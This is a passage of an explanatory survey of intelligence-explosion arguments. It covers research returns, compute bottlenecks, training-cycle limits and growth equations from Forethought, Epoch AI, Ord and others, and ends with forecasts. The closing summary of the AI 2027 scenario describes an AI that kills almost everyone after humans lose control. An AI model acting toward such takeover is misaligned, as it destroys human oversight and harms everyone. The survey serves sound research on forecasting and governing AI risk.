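In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson defined the trigger more exactly, as AI that could replace any remote worker in research and development at the leading AI companies. Such a system would have to write code, design experiments and interpret the results, but it could be bad at writing novels. This definition is close to the trigger in Good's 1958 lecture.

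### A loop that can start earlier

Automated AI research could start an intelligence explosion before smarter-than-human AI exists, whereas defenders of the argument had relied on smarter-than-human AI coming first. An AI could be good enough at AI research to start the loop while still worse than people at much else, and the loop might then produce the first smarter-than-human AI.

The loop can start before AI does all of the research. Eth and Davidson argue that progress would speed up well before then. In their example, AI takes over 95% of the tasks and human researchers concentrate on the other 5%, which then get 20 times as much human effort as before. The example is optimistic because it assumes that researchers can move freely to the remaining tasks, and a task does not necessarily go much faster when 20 times as many people work on it.

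The new trigger, automated AI research, answers much of the complaint that forecasters are waiting for an unexplained event, because AI companies are deliberately trying to bring it about. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives reasons to expect companies to automate this work before other research. The work takes place entirely on computers, and the companies can study how their own staff do it and generate the training data themselves.

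People can also measure progress towards the trigger, whereas Yudkowsky had said that nobody had a graph of progress towards his threshold of strong self-improvement. A company can test each new system on research tasks and record how fast its own software is improving. Eth and Davidson proposed that companies do both, and that they promise not to let software progress exceed a set pace, such as five times the recent pace, without special precautions.

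Defenders who expect the loop to help produce smarter-than-human AI can no longer tell critics that the explosion plays no part in producing it. Critics can then fairly ask how an AI that is good at AI research would go on to surpass people at everything else. Good defined his machine as far more intelligent than its designers, but an AI that merely equals human researchers has no such lead. It has to make up for this in numbers and speed, and whether that is enough depends on how hard the remaining improvements are to find.

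In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert argued that AI was becoming better at many tasks at once and would not become superhuman in narrow ones. If he is right, AI may not be able to do AI research much before it reaches human level in most other intellectual work. That would affect when the loop of AI improving AI starts, but would not prevent it.

### How many researchers

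The advantage in numbers could be very large, because training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computers used to train such a model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to rise to many millions within a few years.

However, the first automated researchers might be slow. Some AI models do better when they spend longer on a problem, so a system might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. That time would fall as the software became more efficient, and Eth and Davidson expected automated researchers to far outnumber human ones soon afterwards.

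They estimated that AI software doubled in efficiency about every six months, and guessed that automation might cut this to a month or two. The six-month estimate was a compromise between two measurements of large language models. The computing power needed to train a model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, and the price of running one had halved about every 3.6 months. The eight-month figure leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training, while the 3.6-month figure includes the effects of cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

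Even a sudden jump from six months to one would not by itself be an explosion, because progress might then settle at the new speed or slow down as the easier improvements ran out. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two copies. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, they last 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of copies doubles each time.

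### The growth equation

Most recent models put the same idea into an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. L is research effort, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The other two quantities describe why progress might slow down:

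- λ measures duplicated effort and is at most 1. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ = 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because they get in one another's way.
- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The percentage growth rate of A is δ L^λ / A^β, so if β = 1, a fixed team improves its software at half the rate once efficiency has doubled.

With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows for any β above zero. It stays exponential only if research effort keeps growing.

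When AI does the research, effort grows with efficiency. Toby Ord explains this step in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If C is the computing power available, the amount of AI labour is:

L = C × A

More efficient software means that the same computers can run more researchers. Solomonoff had made a similar move in 1985, except that his researchers multiplied because computing became cheaper. Substituting for L gives:

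dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, A grows exponentially when the exponent 1 + λ − β equals 1, and faster than exponentially when it is greater than 1. The second case requires λ to be greater than β. Returns are therefore usually defined as:

r = λ / β

In a field where efficiency grows steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, and the threshold is r = 1. It has much the same function as Yudkowsky's k, though k compares one gain with the next. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which also has a threshold of 1 but otherwise takes different values. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, r as defined here is 1.25, while Ord's r is 1.2.

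In these equations, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose that λ = 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If β = 0.8, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the total approaches a limit:

6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + 4.0 + … ≈ 46 months

In this case, efficiency would become infinite after 46 months. If β = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so efficiency would keep growing but never become infinite. The table shows how many times more efficient the software would be than at the start.

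| Value of β | Returns r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 4.5 times | 38 times | 1,800 times |
| 1.0 | 1 | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 3.7 times | 10 times | 24 times |

As with Bostrom's formula, the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart at first, but by the third year they differ enormously.

The value of r shows whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is still 1.25, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the limit rises from 46 months to almost 90. Automation might well duplicate a lot of effort, because millions of copies of one system could all have the same ideas.

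Nobody who uses these equations expects efficiency to become infinite. The infinity also depends on making A's growth rate proportional to a power of A. Ord points out that if the rate were proportional to A log(A) instead, progress would accelerate forever, but A would never become infinite in a finite time. This might happen if each researcher's contribution rose only with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. The 46 months in the example are therefore roughly when the equation would have to fail, not a forecast of what the software could do by then.

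### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson relied mainly on estimates from the research group Epoch AI. In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and Epoch AI's central estimate of r was 1.4. Epoch AI made similar estimates for four other kinds of software.

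| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Four of the five estimates are above the threshold of 1, but they are weaker evidence than this suggests. Eth and Davidson considered the estimate for image recognition more relevant to leading AI systems than the other four, and its range of 0.8 to 2.4 means the true value could easily be below 1. Language models are more relevant still, but for these they had only a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI, which put r at least as high as in image recognition.

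The estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency, because Epoch AI studied the computing power needed to train an image recognition system, while the number of automated researchers depends on the computing power needed to run AI systems. Eth and Davidson expected both kinds of efficiency to improve at similar rates. They also thought the estimates might be too low, because developers could use more efficient training to build larger and more capable systems. They argued that most of the practical value of recent AI progress came from new abilities rather than from needing less computing power for old ones.

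Another problem may make these estimates too high instead. Researchers' computing power grew over the same years, which let them run more experiments and discover methods that work only on a large scale. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to research effort may therefore have come from new chips. If the stock of chips were fixed, new ideas might be much harder to find. Eth and Davidson first put r between about 1 and 4, then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for this.

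Values within that range imply very different outcomes. With λ = 1 and r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and efficiency rises in a straight line. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so if the first took a month, efficiency would become infinite in less than four months. Davidson and his colleague Thomas Houlden later made their own estimate of r, which Forethought reports as 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The central value is just above the threshold, but the range is too wide to establish whether r exceeds it.

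Even returns below 1 might bring a period of very fast progress. Eth and Davidson considered a case where r = 0.7 and software efficiency first doubles in one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about thirtyfold in 300 days. They thought this might be comparable to a year of recent progress from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. AI could already do the work of its developers by then, so people might find this progress hard to manage even though it was slowing.

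Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI reviewed this evidence in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They made new estimates by counting published papers, and the central estimate for language models was again above 1, with wide uncertainty. But they thought paper counts were a poor measure of effort. For example, modern language models use residual connections, a technique from computer vision research, so counting only language papers leaves out some of the research that made these models possible.

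Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight in research effort and staff one-third, they found that effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, which puts r at about 0.96, slightly below the threshold of 1. OpenAI also learns from outside researchers, whose numbers probably grew more slowly, so counting them would lower the growth in effort and raise r. But correcting for a fixed supply of compute would cut all their estimates of r to about a third, putting all of them below 1.

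Ho and Whitfill had a more basic doubt about the equation. Jones designed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. Automated research might multiply the number of researchers by thousands within a few years, and nobody has seen whether the equation holds under those conditions. Ho and Whitfill concluded that further analysis of historical data would add little and that researchers should run experiments. They suggested, for example, randomly assigning researchers different amounts of computing power and measuring how much they discover.

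This is a sensible reading of the evidence, because the estimates make an explosion from software alone a serious possibility but don't justify confidence in one. Their central values are so close to 1 that a reasonable change in how to count researchers can move them across that threshold.

### Chips and factories

Even if r for software is below 1, an intelligence explosion might still happen through better chips or more of them. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops and gives rough estimates for each. In the table, "room for growth" is how far each loop could raise effective computing power, from software and chips together, before nearing physical limits.

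| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip design | Research at chipmakers and their suppliers | Many months to put new designs into production | About 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Building and running the factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | 10⁵ times |

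Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip design, then chip production. Chip design, like software research, is mostly desk work, but specialists pass much of the knowledge to one another without it ever reaching an AI company's training data. Testing a design also takes physical experiments. Production requires capable robots, and robots have improved relatively slowly.

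The chances run in the reverse order because the later loops face weaker diminishing returns. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so production starts near the threshold, and any improvement in the robots pushes it over. Scarce raw materials could pull it back below. For chip design, each doubling of research effort has historically produced roughly five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys, which is well above the threshold. Forethought gives this loop only 65% because some of the past effort went into equipment and experiments, which AI would not automatically supply, and because chips are closer to their physical limits than before. These percentages are judgments, and they leave out regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow the process.

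The loops can strengthen one another. Suppose AI does both software and chip research, and each doubling of effort brings 0.7 of a doubling in software efficiency and 0.5 of a doubling in chip performance. Neither loop would accelerate on its own. But AI labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so each doubling of effort leads to 1.2 further doublings, and the two loops together accelerate. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip design together and about 90% for all three loops.

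An explosion that needs chips would be slower to start than one that needs only software. Forethought describes a gradual scenario in which the software and chip design loops are too weak to accelerate, and growth begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. Growth then speeds up as robots build more factories, until AI progress doubles within months or less. In another scenario, software improves very quickly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows down, and the chip loops drive growth later. People would have far more warning in the gradual scenario, and more governments would have a say, since no single country makes all the equipment needed to produce advanced chips.

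The room for growth is the most speculative part of the table. Forethought assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts will take about 100,000 times as much computation as a person uses in learning. Matching the human brain's efficiency would account for five of the twelve factors of ten in software improvement, and Forethought guesses that another seven are possible beyond that. Twelve factors of ten are about forty doublings. In the example with r = 1.25, the first twenty doublings would take about 43 months and the next twenty would take less than three months, about the time companies now need to train one new model.

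### Feedback through the rest of the economy

Davidson and Houlden worked with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek on a model that covers the whole economy. A draft of January 2026, *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, described research in different industries as a network in which discoveries in one make research in others more productive. The National Bureau of Economic Research later issued the paper, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), as *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

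The model has two kinds of feedback. Through technological feedback, for example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which then run more automated researchers. Through economic feedback, a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The condition for software alone, r > 1, is a special case in which the other loops contribute nothing.

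Partial automation matters in such a model because it decides how strong each loop is. Suppose AI accounts for a share a of the effort in some field, so that doubling the amount of AI labour raises total effort by a factor of 2^a. The condition for that field alone then becomes:

a × r > 1

If r = 1.25, AI has to supply more than 80% of the effort before progress can keep accelerating without extra people or chips. At 50%, the loop speeds up research but can't sustain the acceleration by itself. Progress speeds up further while AI's share is rising, but an explosion from software alone needs nearly complete automation unless returns are very high. This limits how much defenders can claim for a loop that starts early.

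Other industries can make up some of the shortfall. Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress, assuming that software research was fully automated and that 5% of research tasks were automated elsewhere. The simulation reached a mathematical singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. They also found that bottlenecks, the tasks that hold up everything else while people still do them, would not prevent this if AI took over new tasks quickly enough.

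The simulation starts from full automation of software research and does not estimate when that will happen, so it does not show that explosive growth is six years away. Solomonoff's infinity point likewise had to wait for machines that could do human research. The simulation also depends on returns that nobody has measured well. Its most useful result is that explosive growth can occur with quite modest automation outside software research. Showing that the software loop is too weak on its own therefore does not rule out an explosion, because a small contribution from chips or extra spending might be enough to cross the threshold.

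Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models of full automation and found that automating production alone would dramatically raise economic growth, because machines could then build more machines. They were more cautious about automating research, which would speed up the change but might not cause it by itself. Their finding is consistent with the other paper, in which the economy also contributes to the feedback. It also leaves open the possibility of an intelligence explosion without an economic one, since AI software could improve a thousandfold inside a few companies before the rest of the economy had bought enough robots to raise measured growth.

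### More researchers or better ones

All these calculations measure efficiency, whereas Good's argument was about intelligence. Ord points out that the equation with L = C × A describes a "labour explosion", in which the same computers do the work of more and more researchers, but the individual researchers need not become more intelligent. He regards the result as a kind of lower bound, because an AI at any stage could also work on making its successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so if that sped up progress.

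The model uses computing power per task, which people can measure, so it avoids the difficulty that troubled Felten and Thorstad, whose conclusions depended on which scale they chose for intelligence. But linking computing power to an intelligence explosion then requires an extra assumption. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose text barely stayed coherent, would arguably have little effect on the world. The trigger matters so much in this version of the argument because copies are valuable only if each one can already do useful research.

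Eth and Davidson tried to include intelligence by counting any improvement as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's research output as doubling the number of copies would. This definition is reasonable but hard to apply. One brilliant researcher may achieve something that a thousand ordinary ones never would, in which case greater intelligence adds far more to research output than extra copies do, and the true value of r is higher. But intelligence may have risen much more slowly than efficiency over the past decade, which would make r lower. Ho and Whitfill found very little data on either point.

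Greater efficiency may also help more in some kinds of work than in others. Much of the recent progress in AI came from reinforcement learning on problems where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would bring the same success where nobody can reliably grade the results. A loop driven only by efficiency gains might produce a huge number of AI systems that excel at programming and mathematics but are still worse than people at judging a legal dispute or deciding which scientific question is worth asking. Some AI research requires such judgment, so this weakness could slow the loop.

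## Limits from computing power and from the length of each cycle, 2025 to 2026

Returns above 1 guarantee accelerating progress only in an idealised model where research needs no input except researchers and every improvement takes effect at once. Real AI research also needs chips for experiments and time to train each new system. A shortage of either could slow or stop the feedback loop even if good ideas remained easy to find.

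### A thousand times more researchers on the same chips

Suppose automation gives a company a thousand times as many researchers but no new chips for experiments. Computing power per researcher then falls to a thousandth of what it was. If researchers can make up for this by thinking more, for example by planning experiments more carefully, labour and compute are substitutes, and research speeds up enormously. If every advance needs a large experiment, labour and compute are complements, and most of the new researchers will be waiting for computing power.

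Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A standard formula gives the speed of research, F, from compute K and labour L:

F = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

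α is the weight of compute. The table sets it at one half and compares the speed of research with today's, with the supply of compute fixed.

| Elasticity σ | With 1,000 times as many researchers | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times as fast | no ceiling |
| 1 | 32 times | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0 | no faster | no faster |

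If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on the speed of research. Epoch AI had pointed to one estimate of σ for American manufacturing, about 0.7, which would keep AI progress below about six times its present speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates for other fields imply ceilings of between 2 and 100 times. The ceiling also depends on α, the weight given to compute. If α is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, the ceilings of 32 and 6 times fall to about 8 and 3.

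Progress would slow after reaching the ceiling, because ideas would keep getting harder to find and extra researchers could no longer compensate. In the earlier example, λ = 1, β = 0.8 and software efficiency at first doubles in six months. If unlimited researchers arrived at once and the ceiling were 32, efficiency would rise about 76-fold in ten and a half months, after which progress would be back to its original pace. The same rise would take about three years at the original pace. With a ceiling of 6, efficiency would rise only about ninefold in nine months, or roughly a year and a half's progress at the original pace.

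### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of σ for AI research. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research.

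They inferred σ from what the companies bought. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that wages made up a shrinking share of their research spending. When buyers spend a growing share of their budget on something as it gets cheaper, they are using it in place of other things. This version of the estimate gives σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

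The other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its leading models, since tests on small models may not show what works on large ones. Each calculation got cheaper, but the leading models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Spending still shifted from wages to experiments. When buyers spend a growing share of their budget on something as it gets more expensive, they cannot easily do without it, so here the same shift suggests that researchers and experiments are complements. The estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

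The choice between these versions decides what an explosion from software alone would require:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. With a weight of one-third for labour, r would have to be above 3, which is why Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute cut their estimates to a third.
- If σ is below 1, improvements would have to get easier to find as software got better. A fixed team of human researchers would then produce an explosion by itself, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

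Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This fixes the number of frontier experiments at the same level every year, even though that number is one of the two inputs in the second version. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a change in the true ratio over the decade could distort them badly.

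The estimate of 2.58 also depends on how the price of compute is calculated, and it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used another method. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but their own conditions set a threshold at 1, which lies between the two estimates. The difference might not matter in practice for a long time, because an elasticity (σ) of 0.89 puts the ceiling at roughly 300 times today's speed if compute and labour have equal weight. How far σ is below 1 therefore matters more than whether it is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

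### Cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Researchers might compensate for a shortage of chips by reducing the computation each experiment uses. If a new method halves the computation a model needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. But their company will probably also use the method to train a more capable leading model. An experiment near the size of the new model then takes as large a share of the company's chips as before, so the number of frontier experiments does not rise.

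Forethought doubts that frontier experiments matter so much. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably. If these experiments had been essential, algorithms should have improved more slowly, and Forethought sees no sign that they did. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence against a partial bottleneck, because the number of researchers and total compute both grew over those years and may have made up for the loss.

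Researchers can also run smaller experiments and extrapolate. If tests at a thousandth of the leading model's size are just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this speeds up research but does not change the condition for an explosion. To change that condition, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, so that they could learn from tests at an ever smaller fraction of the leading model's size.

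Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think this is plausible. Their paper, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, notes that researchers can already predict some things about large models from very small ones. But they may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales, and the paper calls the evidence on compute "mixed".

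Automated researchers could also choose their experiments better and stop unpromising ones early. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems are already better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will succeed. But better choices can only help so much, because someone still has to run the worthwhile experiments. If nine out of ten experiments were a waste, perfect choices would let the company run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Any further gain would require more chips or experiments that need less computing power.

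Forethought gives several reasons to expect σ to be higher in AI research than in manufacturing. Manufacturing data usually cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of workers to equipment, whereas automation might change the ratio of researchers to chips by a factor of thousands. Over longer periods, firms also reorganise production around whatever they have plenty of, and fast-thinking AI systems might do so within weeks. The usual estimates also measure the effect of adding workers rather than the effect of having better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

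Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so compute probably would not limit an explosion until its later stages. It gives a 10% to 40% chance of an extreme explosion, in which software alone would multiply effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. These numbers are informed guesses, based largely on conversations with researchers about how much compute they could save by redesigning experiments. Nobody has tried to make research 30 times as fast on a fixed supply of chips.

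### When growth reaches infinity

Even with plenty of chips, a company cannot use an improved AI system to design the next one until it has trained the system. Toby Ord's paper of August 2026 examines how this generation time affects an explosion. Ord begins with a more general equation than the ones economists use:

dA/dt = f(A)

A is any measure of an AI's ability or efficiency, and f(A) is how fast it grows at each level. The growth equation with automated researchers is a special case in which f(A) is a constant multiplied by a power of A. At a given level, a small further gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives:

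t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite and f(A) stays above zero, A reaches infinity at a definite date, where its graph has a vertical asymptote. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If f(A) = A, the integral is infinite. A then grows exponentially and eventually passes any given level, but it is finite at every date.

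Any power of A above 1 makes the integral finite. The condition also shows why Ord's exception, f(A) = A log(A), has no such date. Using natural logarithms, its integral grows like log(log(A)), which is extremely slow but has no upper limit. The solution is:

A = A₀^(eᵗ)

Starting from 2, A reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. A grows far faster than exponentially but is finite at every date. Kurzweil preferred this form of growth in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

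Such cases become much more likely once the model accounts for how long each cycle lasts. Without cycle length, they look like a narrow exception. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1, as in f(A) = A log(A)², brings back the asymptote, while diminishing returns could easily make growth slower than A log(A).

### Successors that take six months each

AI companies improve their systems in steps, whereas in a differential equation model every improvement, however small, immediately helps to produce the next. If each system takes six months to train and can then start work on its successor, there will be ten successors after five years, and their combined improvement will be finite because each step is finite.

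This holds however large the improvements are. Suppose ability starts at 2 and each successor squares it, giving 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. The tenth successor has an ability of 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits but is still finite. In the six months leading to that successor, ability doubles 512 times, or once every nine hours or less on average. Doubling times can therefore shrink towards zero without any vertical asymptote. Ability can reach infinity by a definite date only if infinitely many cycles finish before then, which requires the cycles to become shorter.

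The cycles also have to shorten quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. If they take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, halving each time as in Yudkowsky's four-year sum, the total approaches 12 months. If the first takes 6 months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last, the total approaches five years. But if they take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on, with the nth lasting 6/n months, the total grows without limit, even though the cycles shrink towards zero.

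If the total time is finite, the size of each improvement hardly matters. Adding the same amount of ability in every cycle is enough to produce an asymptote, because infinitely many cycles finish before the limiting date. The amounts can even shrink, provided their sum has no limit. Ord proves that a finite total time and unlimited ability are each necessary for an asymptote and together sufficient, so larger gains in each cycle cannot make up for cycles that shorten too slowly.

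Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, found a related limit with a different model, in which an improvement speeds up research only after a delay. A number much like Yudkowsky's k measures the strength of the feedback. If that number is 2 and the delay is half a year, the effects of a small improvement can at most double every half-year, or quadruple every year, however much research effort the company adds. Halving the delay raises the maximum to sixteenfold a year. A company with abundant researchers would therefore gain more from shortening its cycles than from adding researchers.

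### When cycles stop getting shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero. Suppose each system has twice the ability of the last, the first cycle takes six months, and each cycle is 10% shorter than the one before until they reach a minimum of one month. Reaching that minimum takes 17 cycles, or about 50 months. Growth is faster than exponential during this period because the doublings come closer together. After that, ability doubles every month, so growth is exponential again, but at about 4,100-fold a year instead of the initial fourfold.

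Ord expects that in an explosion, AI progress would start at the pace human researchers can sustain, accelerate as machines took over and shortened the cycles, and then settle at a much faster exponential rate. Eventually it would level off as the systems approached some limit on ability. If each cycle added a fixed amount of ability instead of doubling it, growth in the steady phase would be linear. If the improvements kept growing fast enough from cycle to cycle, growth could stay faster than exponential even with cycles of constant length.

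How short the cycles could become depends on which part of the system is improving. Designing a new generation of chipmaking machinery can take decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI can take only seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. A loop that improved only the scaffold would be very fast, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes because the model itself would stay the same.

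The main training, which can take three months or more, is therefore the most obvious obstacle. Chan and colleagues note that companies might avoid repeating it by improving the same model several times with additional training. More efficient methods also shorten the training needed to reach a given ability. However, a company that makes training twice as efficient can train an equally capable system in half the time or a more capable one in the same time, but it cannot use the whole gain for both. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far such methods could shorten the cycle.

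### Explosions and singularities

A minimum generation time would rule out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but not an intelligence explosion. Ord gives the example of an AI whose ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. If the pattern continued, ability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. It would rise about 1,300-fold in the first year and three-trillion-fold in two years, but would never become infinite.

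Burtsev's simulations similarly show that the transition can be fast despite a fixed delay of half a year and a ceiling on ability. In the case with the strongest feedback, AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less than half a year, compared with 72 years without feedback. Burtsev chose the values for illustration, so these results are not forecasts.

Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a mathematical singularity, in which AI capabilities become infinite in a finite time, so a minimum generation time would rule it out by definition. Chan and colleagues define it as the compression of years of progress into months or less, which does not require infinite growth. The difference matters because an explosion without a singularity could still be dangerous. Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring many of the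 same dangers.

A singularity can also occur without an explosion, depending on how ability is measured. Suppose an AI's score on one kind of task is its average number of attempts per mistake. At 90% accuracy the score is 10, at 99% it is 100, and at 100% it is infinite. The graph would have a vertical asymptote on the day the AI stopped making mistakes, even if it could do nothing else. Ord warns that time horizons have a similar weakness, because an infinite time horizon would mean only that the AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test.

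## Forecasts that build the explosion into their dates, 2023 to 2026

None of these equations gives a calendar date, so forecasters have to estimate separately when AI research will be automated. Since 2023, some have assumed that AI will speed up research enough before then to make automation arrive sooner. In these forecasts, the feedback loop helps cause the event that is supposed to trigger it. Critics can remove the loop from the calculation to see how much the date depends on it.

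### Before the milestone or after it

In Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, the feedback loop begins before AI reaches human level. Davidson defined "takeoff" as the period between when AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value, and when it can do all of them. His takeoff therefore ends at about the human level, where most writers say takeoff begins. In his model, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms. As the share rises, investors spend more on AI, and AI does more of the research on chips and software. Effective compute then grows faster, which raises the share further.

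Davidson's median for the whole period was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The model has no single trigger event, because AI does a little of the research at the start and all of it at the end. AI's contribution makes his date for full automation earlier than it would be if people did all the research. The 2.9 years is hard to check against events because there is no agreed measure of the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, and so no agreed start date.

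In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the intelligence explosion would begin after AI could do the work of an AI researcher, which he thought could plausibly happen by 2027. He reached that date by extending the trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, each of which had been growing about threefold a year, and adding the gains from turning chatbots into agents that could carry out long tasks. Once AI could do a researcher's work, companies would run hundreds of millions of copies, which might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Superintelligence would follow before the end of the decade.

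The 2027 date does not depend on the loop, because people were doing the research behind both trends. If automated researchers added little, Aschenbrenner's date for superintelligence would change, but the 2027 date would not. A critic who asks how the first automated researcher will come about has to dispute the trends or the assumption that more effective compute will keep producing more ability. Vinge and Kurzweil had faced the same questions about hardware, though they extended their trends over decades and Aschenbrenner extended his over about three years. By December 2026, just before Aschenbrenner's year began, AI had taken over much of the work of AI research but not all of it.

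### The chain in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has the loop in both places. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. AI gets better at programming until it can take over all of the company's coding in early 2027, and about a year later it is far better than the best people at every intellectual task. In one ending, the companies and governments keep racing and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down enough to keep control.

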